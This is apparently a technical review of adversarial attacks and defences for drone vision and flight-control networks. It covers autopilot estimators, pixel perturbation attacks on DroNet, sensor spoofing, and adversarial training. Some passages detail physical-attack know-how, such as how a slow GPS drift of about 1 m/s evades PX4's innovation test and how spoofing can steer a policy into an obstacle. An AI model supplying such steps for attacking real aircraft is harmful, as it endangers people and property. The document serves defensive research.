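# Adversarial Training and Defensive Distillation for Drone Vision and Control Networks under Sensor Spoofing

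## How drones use neural networks to fly, and how their inputs can be falsified

An uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. The drones discussed here are mostly small multirotors that fly partly or wholly by themselves, and some use a neural network for part of the steering. The network takes a camera image, or the drone's estimated position and speed, and outputs a steering angle, a speed or a set of motor commands. An attacker who can falsify the input can therefore influence the flight without altering the drone's software.

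Researchers have tried two main ways of hardening the network itself. Adversarial training trains it on inputs altered to increase its error. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the outputs of a first, to make the second less sensitive to small input changes. How well either method can work depends on where the network is used in the aircraft and what happens to measurements before they reach it.

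### From sensors to motors

Two open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, recur in the research. ArduPilot runs on more than a million vehicles, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2025). PX4 divides flying among three kinds of component. An estimator combines sensor readings to compute the vehicle's state, meaning its position, velocity and attitude (how it is tilted and turned). A controller compares that state with a target and computes a correction. A mixer translates a correction such as "turn right" into a command for each motor.

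The fastest readings come from the inertial measurement unit (IMU), a chip whose gyroscopes measure rotation rate and whose accelerometers measure acceleration. PX4's drivers typically sample it 1,000 times a second and publish the result 250 times a second. A GPS receiver supplies position and velocity about ten times a second, a magnetometer gives heading, and a barometer gives height. Some drones add a range finder, or an optical-flow sensor that measures how fast the ground moves past.

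The controllers form a chain. Konapalli and colleagues reconstructed it for ArduPilot's multirotor firmware from the source code. A position controller running at 50 Hz turns a position error into a desired velocity. A velocity controller at 100 Hz turns that into a desired acceleration, which determines how far the drone must tilt. Attitude and rotation-rate controllers at 400 Hz produce the tilt, and the motors receive new commands at 400 to 490 Hz. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show the same order. Every controller in the chain starts from one subtraction:

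$$e(t) = \text{target}(t) - \text{measurement}(t)$$

The "measurement" in this formula is the estimator's output, so false data that shifts the estimate can also move the drone. Suppose a drone is hovering at its target position when a false signal shifts its estimated position 5 metres to the east. The position controller computes a 5-metre error and flies the drone west until the estimate matches the target. The drone is then 5 metres west of its target, even though each controller has worked as designed.

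False data can enter this loop at several points. An attacker can direct a false physical signal at a sensor, or alter the data on its way from the sensor to the computer. In much of the laboratory work on vision networks, the experimenter changes a stored image before the network processes it. An attacker can also forge radio commands, because MAVLink, the messaging protocol that ArduPilot and PX4 share, has neither encryption nor authentication by default. Hardening the network does not stop forged commands, because they bypass it.

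### The Kalman filter and its rejection test

Both autopilots estimate their state with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that alternates between predicting the state and correcting the prediction. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains the steps in an early version of its filter, on which the current one is based. In the prediction step, the filter adds up the gyroscope's rotation rates to get the drone's attitude, accelerations to get velocity, and velocity to get position. Small errors accumulate so quickly that prediction alone works for only a few seconds.

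When a GPS reading arrives, the filter therefore compares it with the predicted position. Engineers call the difference the innovation. The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,\bigl(z - h(x_{\text{pred}})\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is the reading, $h(x_{\text{pred}})$ is the reading that the prediction implies, and $K$, the Kalman gain, sets how far the estimate moves. For a single coordinate, $K = P/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ is the assumed variance of the sensor. With $P = 1$ and $R = 4$ square metres, the gain is 0.2, so a GPS reading 5 metres away from the prediction moves the estimate by 1 metre. A GPS position reading can also correct quantities it did not measure, such as the velocity, the angles and the gyroscope's estimated bias, because the filter tracks how their errors are correlated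 with the position error.

Before applying a correction, the filter checks whether the innovation is plausible. PX4 sets a limit for each type of sensor, in standard deviations, and logs a test ratio, which is the innovation relative to that limit. In the example above, the innovation has a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres, so with a limit of three standard deviations, or about 6.7 metres, the filter would accept the 5-metre discrepancy but reject one of 20 metres. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* lists test ratios below 0.3 as typical in flight with good sensors, which leaves a wide gap between ordinary noise and the rejection limit.

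This test catches sudden jumps much better than slow drifts. Once a small false offset has shifted the estimate, the filter compares the next reading with the shifted estimate, so a slightly larger offset can pass. The limit restricts how fast an attacker can move the estimate more than it restricts how far they can move it.

The filter can start using GPS data again after rejecting it. PX4's default GPS mode is designed on the assumption that satellite positioning is generally reliable and will recover. If the filter has rejected GPS data for long enough and has no other source of position, it resets its estimate to the GPS position, even if that position is false. PX4's "dead-reckoning" mode avoids these resets as long as another source of position or velocity, such as optical flow, remains available. Neither mode can detect false GPS data while the drone is starting up, because the filter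 has nothing to compare it with.

Because PX4 uses IMU data only for prediction, it never applies the innovation test to them directly, and a corrupted gyroscope can make an accurate GPS reading look like the outlier. PX4 can guard against this by running several filters on different combinations of sensors and selecting the most consistent, but by default it runs only one. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) notes that redundancy checks fail when an attacker falsifies several sensors' readings so that they agree.

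### Vision networks

A camera image usually reaches the network without a Kalman filter checking it for plausibility. The standard example is DroNet, a small convolutional network that Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) built to fly a drone along city streets. It takes a single grey frame of 200 by 200 pixels, processes it through eight layers with about 320,000 parameters, and then splits into two outputs.

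The network outputs a steering angle and a collision probability. Predicting the steering angle is a regression problem, so the answer is a continuous number and can be wrong by any amount. Predicting collisions is a classification problem with the classes "collision" and "no collision". Loquercio and colleagues trained the steering output on a public set of more than 70,000 images from car driving, and the collision output on about 32,000 frames that they filmed from a bicycle. On test images, the collision output was correct 95.4% of the time, and the steering output had a root-mean-square error of 0.109, compared with 0.213 for always predicting "straight ahead". Errors caused by an attack must be compared with these errors, which occur without one.

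Neither output drives the motors directly. The collision probability $p_t$ sets the forward speed and the steering output $s_k$, which runs from −1 to 1, sets the yaw angle, meaning the direction in which the drone points:

$$v_k = 0.3\,v_{k-1} + 0.7\,(1-p_t)\,V_{\max} \qquad \theta_k = 0.5\,\theta_{k-1} + 0.5\,\tfrac{\pi}{2}\,s_k$$

Both formulas mix the new command with the previous one to keep the flight smooth. This only slightly reduces the effect of an error that lasts for one frame. If an attack shifts $s_k$ by 0.2, the yaw command changes by 9 degrees after one frame and approaches 18 degrees if the shift persists. The speed formula reduces the effect even less. If a drone has stopped in front of an obstacle, one frame with a collision probability of zero raises the commanded speed to 70% of the maximum.

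In the original flights, the network ran on a separate computer with an ordinary Intel processor. A Parrot Bebop 2.0 sent its frames to this computer over Wi-Fi and received velocity commands in return. Someone could in principle have altered the frames digitally over the wireless link, but Loquercio and colleagues were studying navigation and did not test this.

### Flight policies

The second kind of network takes in numbers that describe the drone's state, sometimes together with an image. Researchers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They call the trained network a policy, a function $\pi_\theta(s) = a$ that maps a state $s$ to an action $a$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. After each action, the training environment returns a reward, a number that scores the step. In *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the drone controller's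 reward rises steeply as the drone nears its goal and falls with excessive tilt and abrupt commands.

Training aims to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. This sum isn't known in advance, so many methods train a second network to estimate it. The estimate, written $Q(s,a)$, is the sum expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts $Q$ towards the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next state, and adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher $Q$. A trained policy usually flies with fixed parameters and no reward signal, so a bad action based on a false position produces no penalty that could correct the policy in flight.

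Policies differ in how much of the autopilot they replace. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) studied a policy that takes a depth image (an image whose pixels record distance), the distance to the target and the target's relative direction. Every 0.1 seconds it outputs a speed and a change of yaw. Convolutional layers first condense the depth image, and the target's distance and direction, which are derived from position, are added afterwards, close to the output. Jung and colleagues argue that this gives those two numbers a relatively large influence on the action. This is plausible given the architecture, but they did not measure the influence separately. With this design, the same obstacle at the same distance can produce different actions, depending on where the target appears to be.

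ARMOR's policy uses no camera. It takes twelve numbers for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates, and outputs position and attitude commands. The experimental module described in PX4's *Neural Networks* replaces every controller and the mixer, turning 15 state numbers into four motor commands. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) reports flights of this design on a real 1.2-kilogram quadcopter. The network has only two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons, and one evaluation takes about 93 microseconds on the flight controller's chip. An external motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the flights did not test how the policy handles false GPS data. PX4 also documents a second experimental controller, RAPTOR, which adapts to different quadcopters without further training.

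### Three kinds of simulated flight

Much of the evidence on attacks comes from simulations that test quite different things. A physics simulator computes how a modelled drone moves under gravity and thrust, and some, such as AirSim, also render what its camera would record. If the simulator has no autopilot, the experimenter can feed the policy any position, because there is no filter to reject it.

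With a simulated autopilot, the real flight code runs on an ordinary computer, which PX4's *Simulation* page calls "software in the loop". The simulator supplies artificial IMU and GPS readings, and the flight code returns motor commands that move the modelled drone. In this set-up, a falsified GPS position does have to pass the Kalman filter. Hardware in the loop, which PX4's *Hardware Simulation* page describes, runs the code on a real flight controller, still with simulated sensor data. In all of these set-ups, the experimenter inserts the false reading as a number, without sending radio waves to an antenna or light to a lens.

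### Perturbing an input and spoofing a sensor

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes in order to cause a large error in the output. For a network $f$, an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and an error measure $L$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\bigl(f(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, as measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|$. A common choice of norm is the largest change to any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 then lets the attacker shift each of DroNet's 40,000 pixels by up to 3% of the range.

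The gradient shows how much the error grows when each pixel becomes slightly brighter, so the attacker knows whether to brighten or darken it. Anyone who holds the network's parameters can compute the gradient in one pass. Tiny changes suffice because the attacker shifts all 40,000 pixels in the harmful direction at once, and their small effects add up. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call an attack white-box if it exploits full access to the model. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must use other methods, such as querying the network or computing the perturbation on a substitute model. Li and colleagues also distinguish digital attacks, which change pixel values, from physical ones, which change something in the scene, such as a road sign.

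Sensor spoofing means feeding a drone's sensor false physical signals so that its readings are wrong. The false reading is usually modelled as the true value plus a bias chosen by the attacker, plus noise. The bias has physical limits. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which taking control of a drone this way was challenging because the attacker had to adjust the false signal in real time. The Kalman filter's test also limits how fast the attacker can shift the filter's estimate. In Jung and colleagues' simulated PX4, the estimate could move by about 1 metre per second along each axis without rejection.

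One spoofing attack that Jung and colleagues tested uses the policy network to search for a false position that makes the drone steer into an obstacle. The attacker needs the policy's parameters, the drone's position and its current depth image. Their more realistic attack needs only the drone's position. It pushes the drone's position estimate steadily in one direction, without gradients, queries or any knowledge of the policy.

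A pixel perturbation, by contrast, is computed from the network's gradients and exploits its sensitivity to changes too small to matter to a human pilot. Adversarial training on such perturbations and defensive distillation both try to reduce that sensitivity. A spoofed position that has drifted 10 metres from the true one is not a small change, and the policy's response may be exactly right for a drone that really is at the spoofed position.

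## What the attackers in these studies are able to change

Every study of attacks on drone networks starts with assumptions about what the attacker knows and which data they can alter. In some studies, the attacker knows every parameter of the network and can change any pixel of a camera frame. In others, the attacker knows only the drone's position and can shift its estimated position by about a metre per second. An attack's success rate applies only to the kind of attacker assumed in the study.

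### Changed pixels in the camera feed

Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, designed two attacks on DroNet, a street-flying network with a steering output and a collision output. The attacker has white-box access to the network and alters camera frames on the Wi-Fi link between the drone and the computer that runs it. Tian and colleagues tested both attacks on DroNet's public images and published network, without flying a drone. Slides by Marcello (2025), with the same title, reproduce the formulas and main results.

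The faster attack is the forward derivative-based nontargeted attack (FNA). Its objective is to move the outputs as far as possible from what they would have been, within a limit on the change to the image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|_2$$

$F(x)$ is the pair of outputs, steering and collision probability, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is Euclidean length. The attacker doesn't need the correct answer for the image, because the comparison is with the network's output on the clean frame.

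FNA approximates this maximum in a single step. The attacker computes how strongly each pixel affects each output, adds the absolute values of the two effects, and keeps the most influential fraction $\gamma$ of the pixels. The attacker then brightens or darkens each of these pixels by a fixed amount $\theta$, choosing the direction that raises the sum of the two outputs. In the published examples, $\theta$ is 0.005 and $\gamma$ is 25%. For a DroNet frame, these settings shift 10,000 of the 40,000 pixels by half a percent of the brightness range, or slightly more than one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image. According to Marcello's slides, hardly perceptible changes could move the collision probability from 0 to 1. The output change grew sharply even when $\gamma$ was small, so a minority of pixels accounts for much of the effect.

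A large output change is not always dangerous. FNA raises both the collision probability and the steering value, and in DroNet's speed formula a higher collision probability slows the drone. Some of the attack's largest effects may therefore be unnecessary stops. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), a study of patterns that fly in the camera's view, makes the related criticism that an attacker who only maximises the error has no control over the outcome and might even improve the network's performance.

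The slower attack, the optimisation-based targeted attack (OTA), turns the problem round. It sets a minimum output change, $\tau$, and looks for the smallest image change that achieves it:

$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \ge \tau$$

Such a condition is hard to optimise directly, so Tian and colleagues replaced it with a penalty for falling short of $\tau$. A weight $c$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the size of the image change. If $c$ is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. The program takes 1,000 gradient steps for each of ten values of $c$, or 10,000 steps per image.

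This is why FNA is faster than OTA. On a workstation with four graphics processors, FNA took about 0.105 seconds per image and OTA about 7.42 seconds. FNA could almost keep up with a camera that takes ten frames a second, but about 74 more frames would arrive before OTA finished its first.

Without a defence, OTA nearly always reached its threshold:

| Required output change (τ) | Equivalent yaw change, if only steering moves | Average change to the image | Attack success rate |
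|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9° | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 22.5° | 10.9% | 99.93% |
| 0.5 | 45° | 16.3% | 98.45% |
| 0.75 | 67.5° | 18.6% | 93.66% |
| 1.0 | 90° | 24.9% | 89.15% |

The yaw column applies DroNet's scaling of the steering output and assumes that the shift persists over many frames.

A steering change of 0.1 is no larger than DroNet's usual error of 0.109, so the 100% success rate in the first row is less alarming than it looks. At a change of 0.25, more than twice that error, OTA still succeeded on 99.93% of images.

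OTA is also "targeted" only in a limited sense. Its condition fixes how far the outputs move but not in which direction, so a left turn counts as much as a right turn, and a change in collision probability alone can satisfy it. Marcello's slides give steering a drone in a specific wrong direction as an example of what OTA can do, but nothing in the formula selects the direction. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors* classifies both attacks as untargeted, which fits the formula better.

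OTA also has no perturbation budget. Any valid image counts as a success if it moves the outputs by $\tau$, however different it looks. The third column gives the length of the perturbation relative to the length of the image, treating both as lists of pixel values. At $\tau = 1$ this is about a quarter. If the change were spread evenly, every pixel would shift by about a quarter of the image's typical brightness, and a person would probably notice. By the same measure, FNA's example settings change an image of medium brightness by only about 0.5%. The two figures are for different output changes, but OTA's perturbations are surprisingly large for a method meant to find the smallest one. Its search may often have stopped well before reaching the minimum.

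An image attack has crashed at least one real drone. In *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a miniature consumer drone, the DJI Tello, used its camera to track a bottle while connected to a desktop computer over Wi-Fi. The attack software trained for ten minutes during the experiment, learning to make the tracker report a false box around the object, and the drone crashed. The software needed only the drone's image stream and could hold back its perturbations until they were effective enough. The target was an object tracker rather than a network that outputs steering angles, and the experiment does not show how often FNA or OTA would crash a drone.

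### Perturbed observations of a flight policy

Errors in a flight policy can accumulate, because each bad action changes what the drone observes next. Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on whole flights in the AirSim simulator. They trained a policy to fly around obstacles to a goal about 20 metres away. The policy received five successive depth images and the distance and bearing of the goal, and it controlled forward speed and yaw rate (up to 45 degrees per second in either direction).

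The attacker knows the policy's parameters and can alter the depth images. The distance and bearing stay correct. To compute the perturbation, Hickling and colleagues used the basic iterative method, which repeats a simple gradient step:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x_i, y)\bigr)$$

In their main setting, $\varepsilon$ was one step of a 256-level image and the method ran 20 times. The depth scale covers 0 to 100 metres, so one step changes the measured distance by about 0.4 metres. The formula doesn't cap the total change, so a pixel that moved in the same direction all 20 times would be wrong by almost 8 metres. Hickling and colleagues describe the distortion at this value of $\varepsilon$ as almost imperceptible, but a change that a person barely notices in a depth image can still matter to a drone that uses the image to measure distance.

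An attack counted as successful if it changed the commanded yaw rate by at least 30 degrees per second, a third of the full range. By this strict standard, success levelled off at about 61%, although one passage gives 68%. Repeating the gradient step 10 or 20 times raised the success rate by 15 to 18% over a single step. Making each step larger helped only up to a point, after which success fell. A policy always outputs some command, and when the image is heavily distorted, that command may happen to be close to the original. The correct bearing also limits the attack, because the policy has learned to turn back towards the goal.

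The attack's effect also depended on the drone's distance from the obstacle. It changed the yaw rate by about 25 degrees per second at 3 metres, about 53 at 2 metres and, for most bearings, about 62 at 1.5 metres, where the drone was already making its sharpest turns. At 1 metre the attack had no effect, whatever its strength. Hickling and colleagues suggest that an obstacle filling the whole image leaves no edges for the attack to exploit.

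A single perturbed step rarely caused a crash, because the drone recovered. Hickling and colleagues therefore attacked five consecutive steps at random moments, and the share of completed courses fell to 35%. The drone flew these runs without the artificial potential field, a hand-written rule that adds a turn away from nearby obstacles to the policy's command. Without the rule, the policy completed 80% of courses when it was not attacked. The abstract instead compares the 35% with 97%, the completion rate with the rule on and no attack. The attack accounts for 45 percentage points of that difference, and removing the rule accounts for the other 17.

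Hickling and colleagues switched the rule off to represent a drone that cannot identify obstacles while under attack. This is reasonable if the rule gets the obstacles' positions from the depth images that the attacker has altered. A drone with a separate range sensor that the attacker cannot affect could keep the rule running and might complete more than 35% of courses, but the experiment did not test this.

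The study's main aim was to detect attacks. One detector tracked how much each part of the policy's internal image summary contributed to its decisions over ten steps. It was about 91% accurate and took about 0.02 seconds per decision, fast enough to use in flight. An earlier version was 80% accurate and took more than 13 seconds. Neither could recover the correct command after it had detected an attack.

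### Biased sensor readings

An attacker who alters a depth image needs access to the data inside the drone's computer or on its way there. Attacks on the sensors work from outside the aircraft, through radio, sound, magnetic fields or light. An attacker who targets the sensors does not need to know anything about the neural network, but has much less control over the numbers that reach it.

Dash and colleagues define one of the more explicit threat models for ARMOR, a flight policy they trained to withstand sensor attacks. Their attacker works intermittently from fixed locations and can bias five kinds of sensor, but cannot alter the onboard software or the motors. Some other studies allow attacks on motor commands. The table lists the physical channels and the biases that Dash and colleagues simulated.

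| Sensor | Physical channel | Simulated bias | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | False satellite signals | Drift of 1–20 m | 60 s |
| Gyroscope | Sound | Oscillation of 1–90° | 60 s |
| Accelerometer | Sound | Oscillation of 0.5–1 m/s² | 30 s |
| Magnetometer | Magnetic or electromagnetic interference | Random error of 10–90° | 60 s |
| Optical flow | Images projected on the ground | Random error of 0.1–0.5 m/s | 30 s |

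These error sizes are assumptions, and the evidence for the attack channels comes from other experiments. In the gyroscope row, for example, the bias is in degrees rather than degrees per second, so it seems to apply to the drone's attitude rather than the raw sensor reading. This method tests a policy against a simplified version of a sensor attack's effects.

The evidence for GPS is the oldest. In 2012, a team led by Todd Humphreys at the University of Texas at Austin took control of a drone with false GPS signals. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover is technically feasible. A few months earlier, Iranians had said they captured a US military drone by spoofing, but nobody had proved it.

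The standard demonstration for gyroscopes is *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015). The small mechanical gyroscopes in drones can resonate at particular sound frequencies, which corrupts their readings. Son and colleagues tested 15 types and found resonance in seven, whose readings varied dozens of times more than normal. They then attacked two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, but the other did not, so a vulnerable gyroscope was not enough to make a drone crash. The attack caused loss of control but did not steer the drone anywhere in particular.

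More recent work has tried to use gyroscope errors to control the drone's path. In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim brought drones into a chosen area with a 10-metre radius in about 85% of attempts. However, they assumed that the attacker could inject the bias, and they describe the result as an upper bound, not a complete physical demonstration.

A moving image on the ground can make a drone's optical-flow sensor register drift when the drone is stationary. Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, showed this on two consumer-grade drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and a drone with an APM 2.5 controller running ArduPilot's multirotor software. They also proposed a filter that discards motion readings inconsistent with the rest. Such a filter fails if the false image fills the sensor's view, because there are no true readings left for comparison.

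The evidence for attacks on magnetometers is less direct. Dash and colleagues cite Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023), who stopped real drones from flying by using electromagnetic interference to corrupt the data link between the inertial measurement unit and the control board. This does not show that an attacker can produce a chosen compass error. Other researchers have disturbed magnetometers with magnetic fields. According to Han and Kim, one attack that manipulates a drone's heading through its magnetometer works only when the drone has no GPS.

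The attacks are not always easy to repeat. In *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 12 of them and at first failed with six. The 12 consisted of six methods in two versions each. One version was as strong as experimenters have shown in practice. In the other, which nobody had demonstrated physically, the attacker defeats all sensors of the same kind at once. In one failed attempt, an outdoor GPS test, the drone's estimated position did not move from its true position.

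Kim and colleagues then used simulation to search for the conditions that each attack requires. Each attack needed an average of 4.4 conditions involving the drone's hardware, software settings and surroundings. Many of these conditions were missing from the original publications. Once the researchers met them and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 succeeded. In 30,059 flight logs from ArduPilot and PX4 users, an average of 57.08% of the configurations met the conditions for an attack.

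The developers of the major autopilots told Kim and colleagues that current hardware and well-tuned filters could counter these attacks. The initial failures partly support that view, since a casual attacker would often fail too. The flight logs weigh against it, because more than half of the configurations in real use were exposed. But the logs alone can't be used to estimate the probability that an attack on a particular drone will succeed, which also depends on whether the attacker can get close enough and adjust the signal correctly.

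### Position spoofing within the autopilot's limits

Jung and colleagues studied how much of a false GPS position an autopilot would accept, and then whether that was enough to make a navigation policy crash. They tested the first question on the PX4 autopilot in the Gazebo simulator, where 35 seconds of spoofing moved its estimated position about 0.00035 degrees away from the true one. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so this is roughly 39 metres, or 1.1 metres per second.

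The attacker made a change every 3 seconds, and the article gives the size of each change as 0.00003 degrees in one place and 0.0003 degrees in another. Only the smaller value fits the result. It is equivalent to 3.3 metres every 3 seconds, or 1.1 metres per second. The larger value would have moved the estimate about 390 metres in 35 seconds, ten times as far as it moved.

Jung and colleagues rounded the rate to 0.1 metres every 0.1 seconds, the interval between their policy's actions. At this rate, 1 metre per second along each axis, an offset takes 20 seconds to reach 20 metres. The largest GPS bias in ARMOR's tests, 20 metres over up to 60 seconds, could therefore pass PX4's test if it grew slowly enough. If it reached 20 metres in 5 seconds, it would be growing four times as fast as the drift Jung and colleagues tested.

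During the experiment, PX4's test ratio stayed below the rejection limit of 1, and Jung and colleagues write that spoofing can keep it under 0.2, which would look like ordinary flight. The experiment shows only that PX4 accepted a drift of 1 metre per second, which they treat as the limit. With the ratio so low, a somewhat faster drift might also have passed. The accepted rate could differ on a drone with other filter settings or additional position sources, such as optical flow.

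The second part used AirSim, with an obstacle placed 100 metres from the drone. In one test, the target was 150 metres away, directly behind the obstacle, and in another it was 30 metres to the side. The attack shifted the position that the policy received by 0.1 metres at every step. The drone hit the obstacle in both tests, but avoided it in the corresponding flights without spoofing. The depth images were correct throughout, so the policy still received accurate information about the obstacle.

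The attack that searches the policy network for a harmful false position also caused a collision in a separate test, which set no limit on the false position. An attacker needs much less knowledge for the slow drift, but would still have to measure the drone's true position from outside, by radar or by sight. Jung and colleagues consider this the main practical obstacle to their attack.

Jung and colleagues report individual flight paths but no success rate over repeated trials, so their results show that a collision is possible but not how likely it is. The policy also never ran with PX4. They measured the acceptable drift in one simulator and applied it as a limit on the policy's input in the other. In a complete system, false GPS readings would also affect the filter's estimates of velocity and attitude, which could make the attack stronger or easier to notice.

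### How the four attackers compare

Physical tests provide the least evidence for the attacks that need the most knowledge of the network. Researchers have repeatedly spoofed the sensors of real drones, but the demonstrations described above targeted conventional flight controllers. The attacks on flight policies took place in simulation.

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Channel | Size limit | Physical demonstration |
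|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed camera pixels (FNA and OTA) | Network parameters and the current frame | Video link to the computer | FNA: a fixed shift of selected pixels; OTA: none | None for DroNet; another image attack crashed a small drone |
| Perturbed depth images | Policy parameters and the current observation | Policy's image input | About 0.4 m of depth per gradient step, for 20 steps | None |
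| Biased sensor readings | None of the network, but often details of the drone's hardware and settings | Radio, sound, magnetic fields or light | Assumed for each sensor, such as 1–20 m for GPS | Yes, on conventional drones |
| Slow position drift | Drone's true position | GPS | About 1 m/s along each axis | GPS spoofing yes; collision of a policy only in simulation |

The limits on perturbation size are in different units, and a defence tuned to one kind of perturbation may give no protection against another. DroNet never receives a GPS position, so training it on images with slightly altered pixels does not protect it against a false one. A policy like the one Jung and colleagues attacked receives both images and position, so its designers would have to choose a range of perturbations for each.

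## Adversarial training of the vision network

In ordinary training, a program gives the network an image, compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. In adversarial training, the program first alters the image, within a set limit, to make the error as large as it can. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the two steps as a single problem:

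$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker searches for the worst perturbation within the budget. In the outer minimum, the defender searches for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average of these worst-case errors. If that average were almost zero, hardly any allowed perturbation could cause a large error on the training images. Training doesn't guarantee this for a real network, because a program can only approximate the inner maximum. The objective also doesn't cover perturbations outside the budget, such as a printed patch that changes a few pixels by a large amount.

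### From one gradient step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the method practical by approximating the inner maximum in a single step. Their fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises the error:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\bigr)$$

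"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes training that gives the original and the perturbed image equal weight. On handwritten digits, with each pixel changed by up to a quarter of the brightness range, this training reduced the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

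One-step training produces a narrow range of perturbations, and a network can learn to resist those without resisting others. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with a large perturbation budget had no robustness to multi-step attacks. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes the same failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under a multi-step attack rapidly drops to about 0%.

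Mądry and colleagues trained instead with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget and takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\bigl(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t),y))\bigr)$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ limits each pixel's change to at most $\varepsilon$. Hickling and colleagues' attack on depth images used the same kind of step without this limit.

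Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images to check whether it finds nearly the worst perturbation. The final errors for each image were close together, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but doesn't rule out a rare, much worse perturbation.

They then trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using seven attack steps per image and a perturbation budget of 8 out of 256 brightness levels. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

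Small networks did worse when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD. Some learned to give the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same network worked well. This matters for drones because they have little computing power. Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, note that aircraft carry lighter models than ground systems do, and that the lighter models are more vulnerable to attack.

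### Robust vision models in 2025 and 2026

PGD is still the basis of robust training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) used four image classifiers trained with three PGD steps per image, three of them for 300 epochs.

Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones in *VanillaBench*. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.3% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. This is a large improvement on the 45.8% from 2017, especially since AutoAttack is a stricter test than PGD alone. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the most robust model reached 78.8% on clean images and 62.1% under attack with a budget of 4 brightness levels.

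Adversarial training still reduces accuracy on clean images, though by less than it used to. On ImageNet, robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same architecture. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the best models of 2026 may do better.

Greater capacity helps a network learn from adversarial training, but size alone does not make it robust. In *Dithering Defense* (2026), attacks with a budget of 3 brightness levels reduced the image-retrieval scores of three undefended general-purpose vision models to below 1.6%. The largest, with 300 million parameters, was as vulnerable as the smallest.

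### What the objective does to a steering output

Most of this research concerns classifiers. A linear model shows what changes for a regression output such as a steering angle. Suppose it computes the steering output as a weighted sum of the pixels, $f(x) = w\cdot x$. If an attacker changes pixel $i$ by $\delta_i$, the output shifts by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. The attacker gets the most from each pixel by brightening it if its weight is positive and darkening it if its weight is negative, so the largest possible shift is

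$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} |w\cdot\delta| = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

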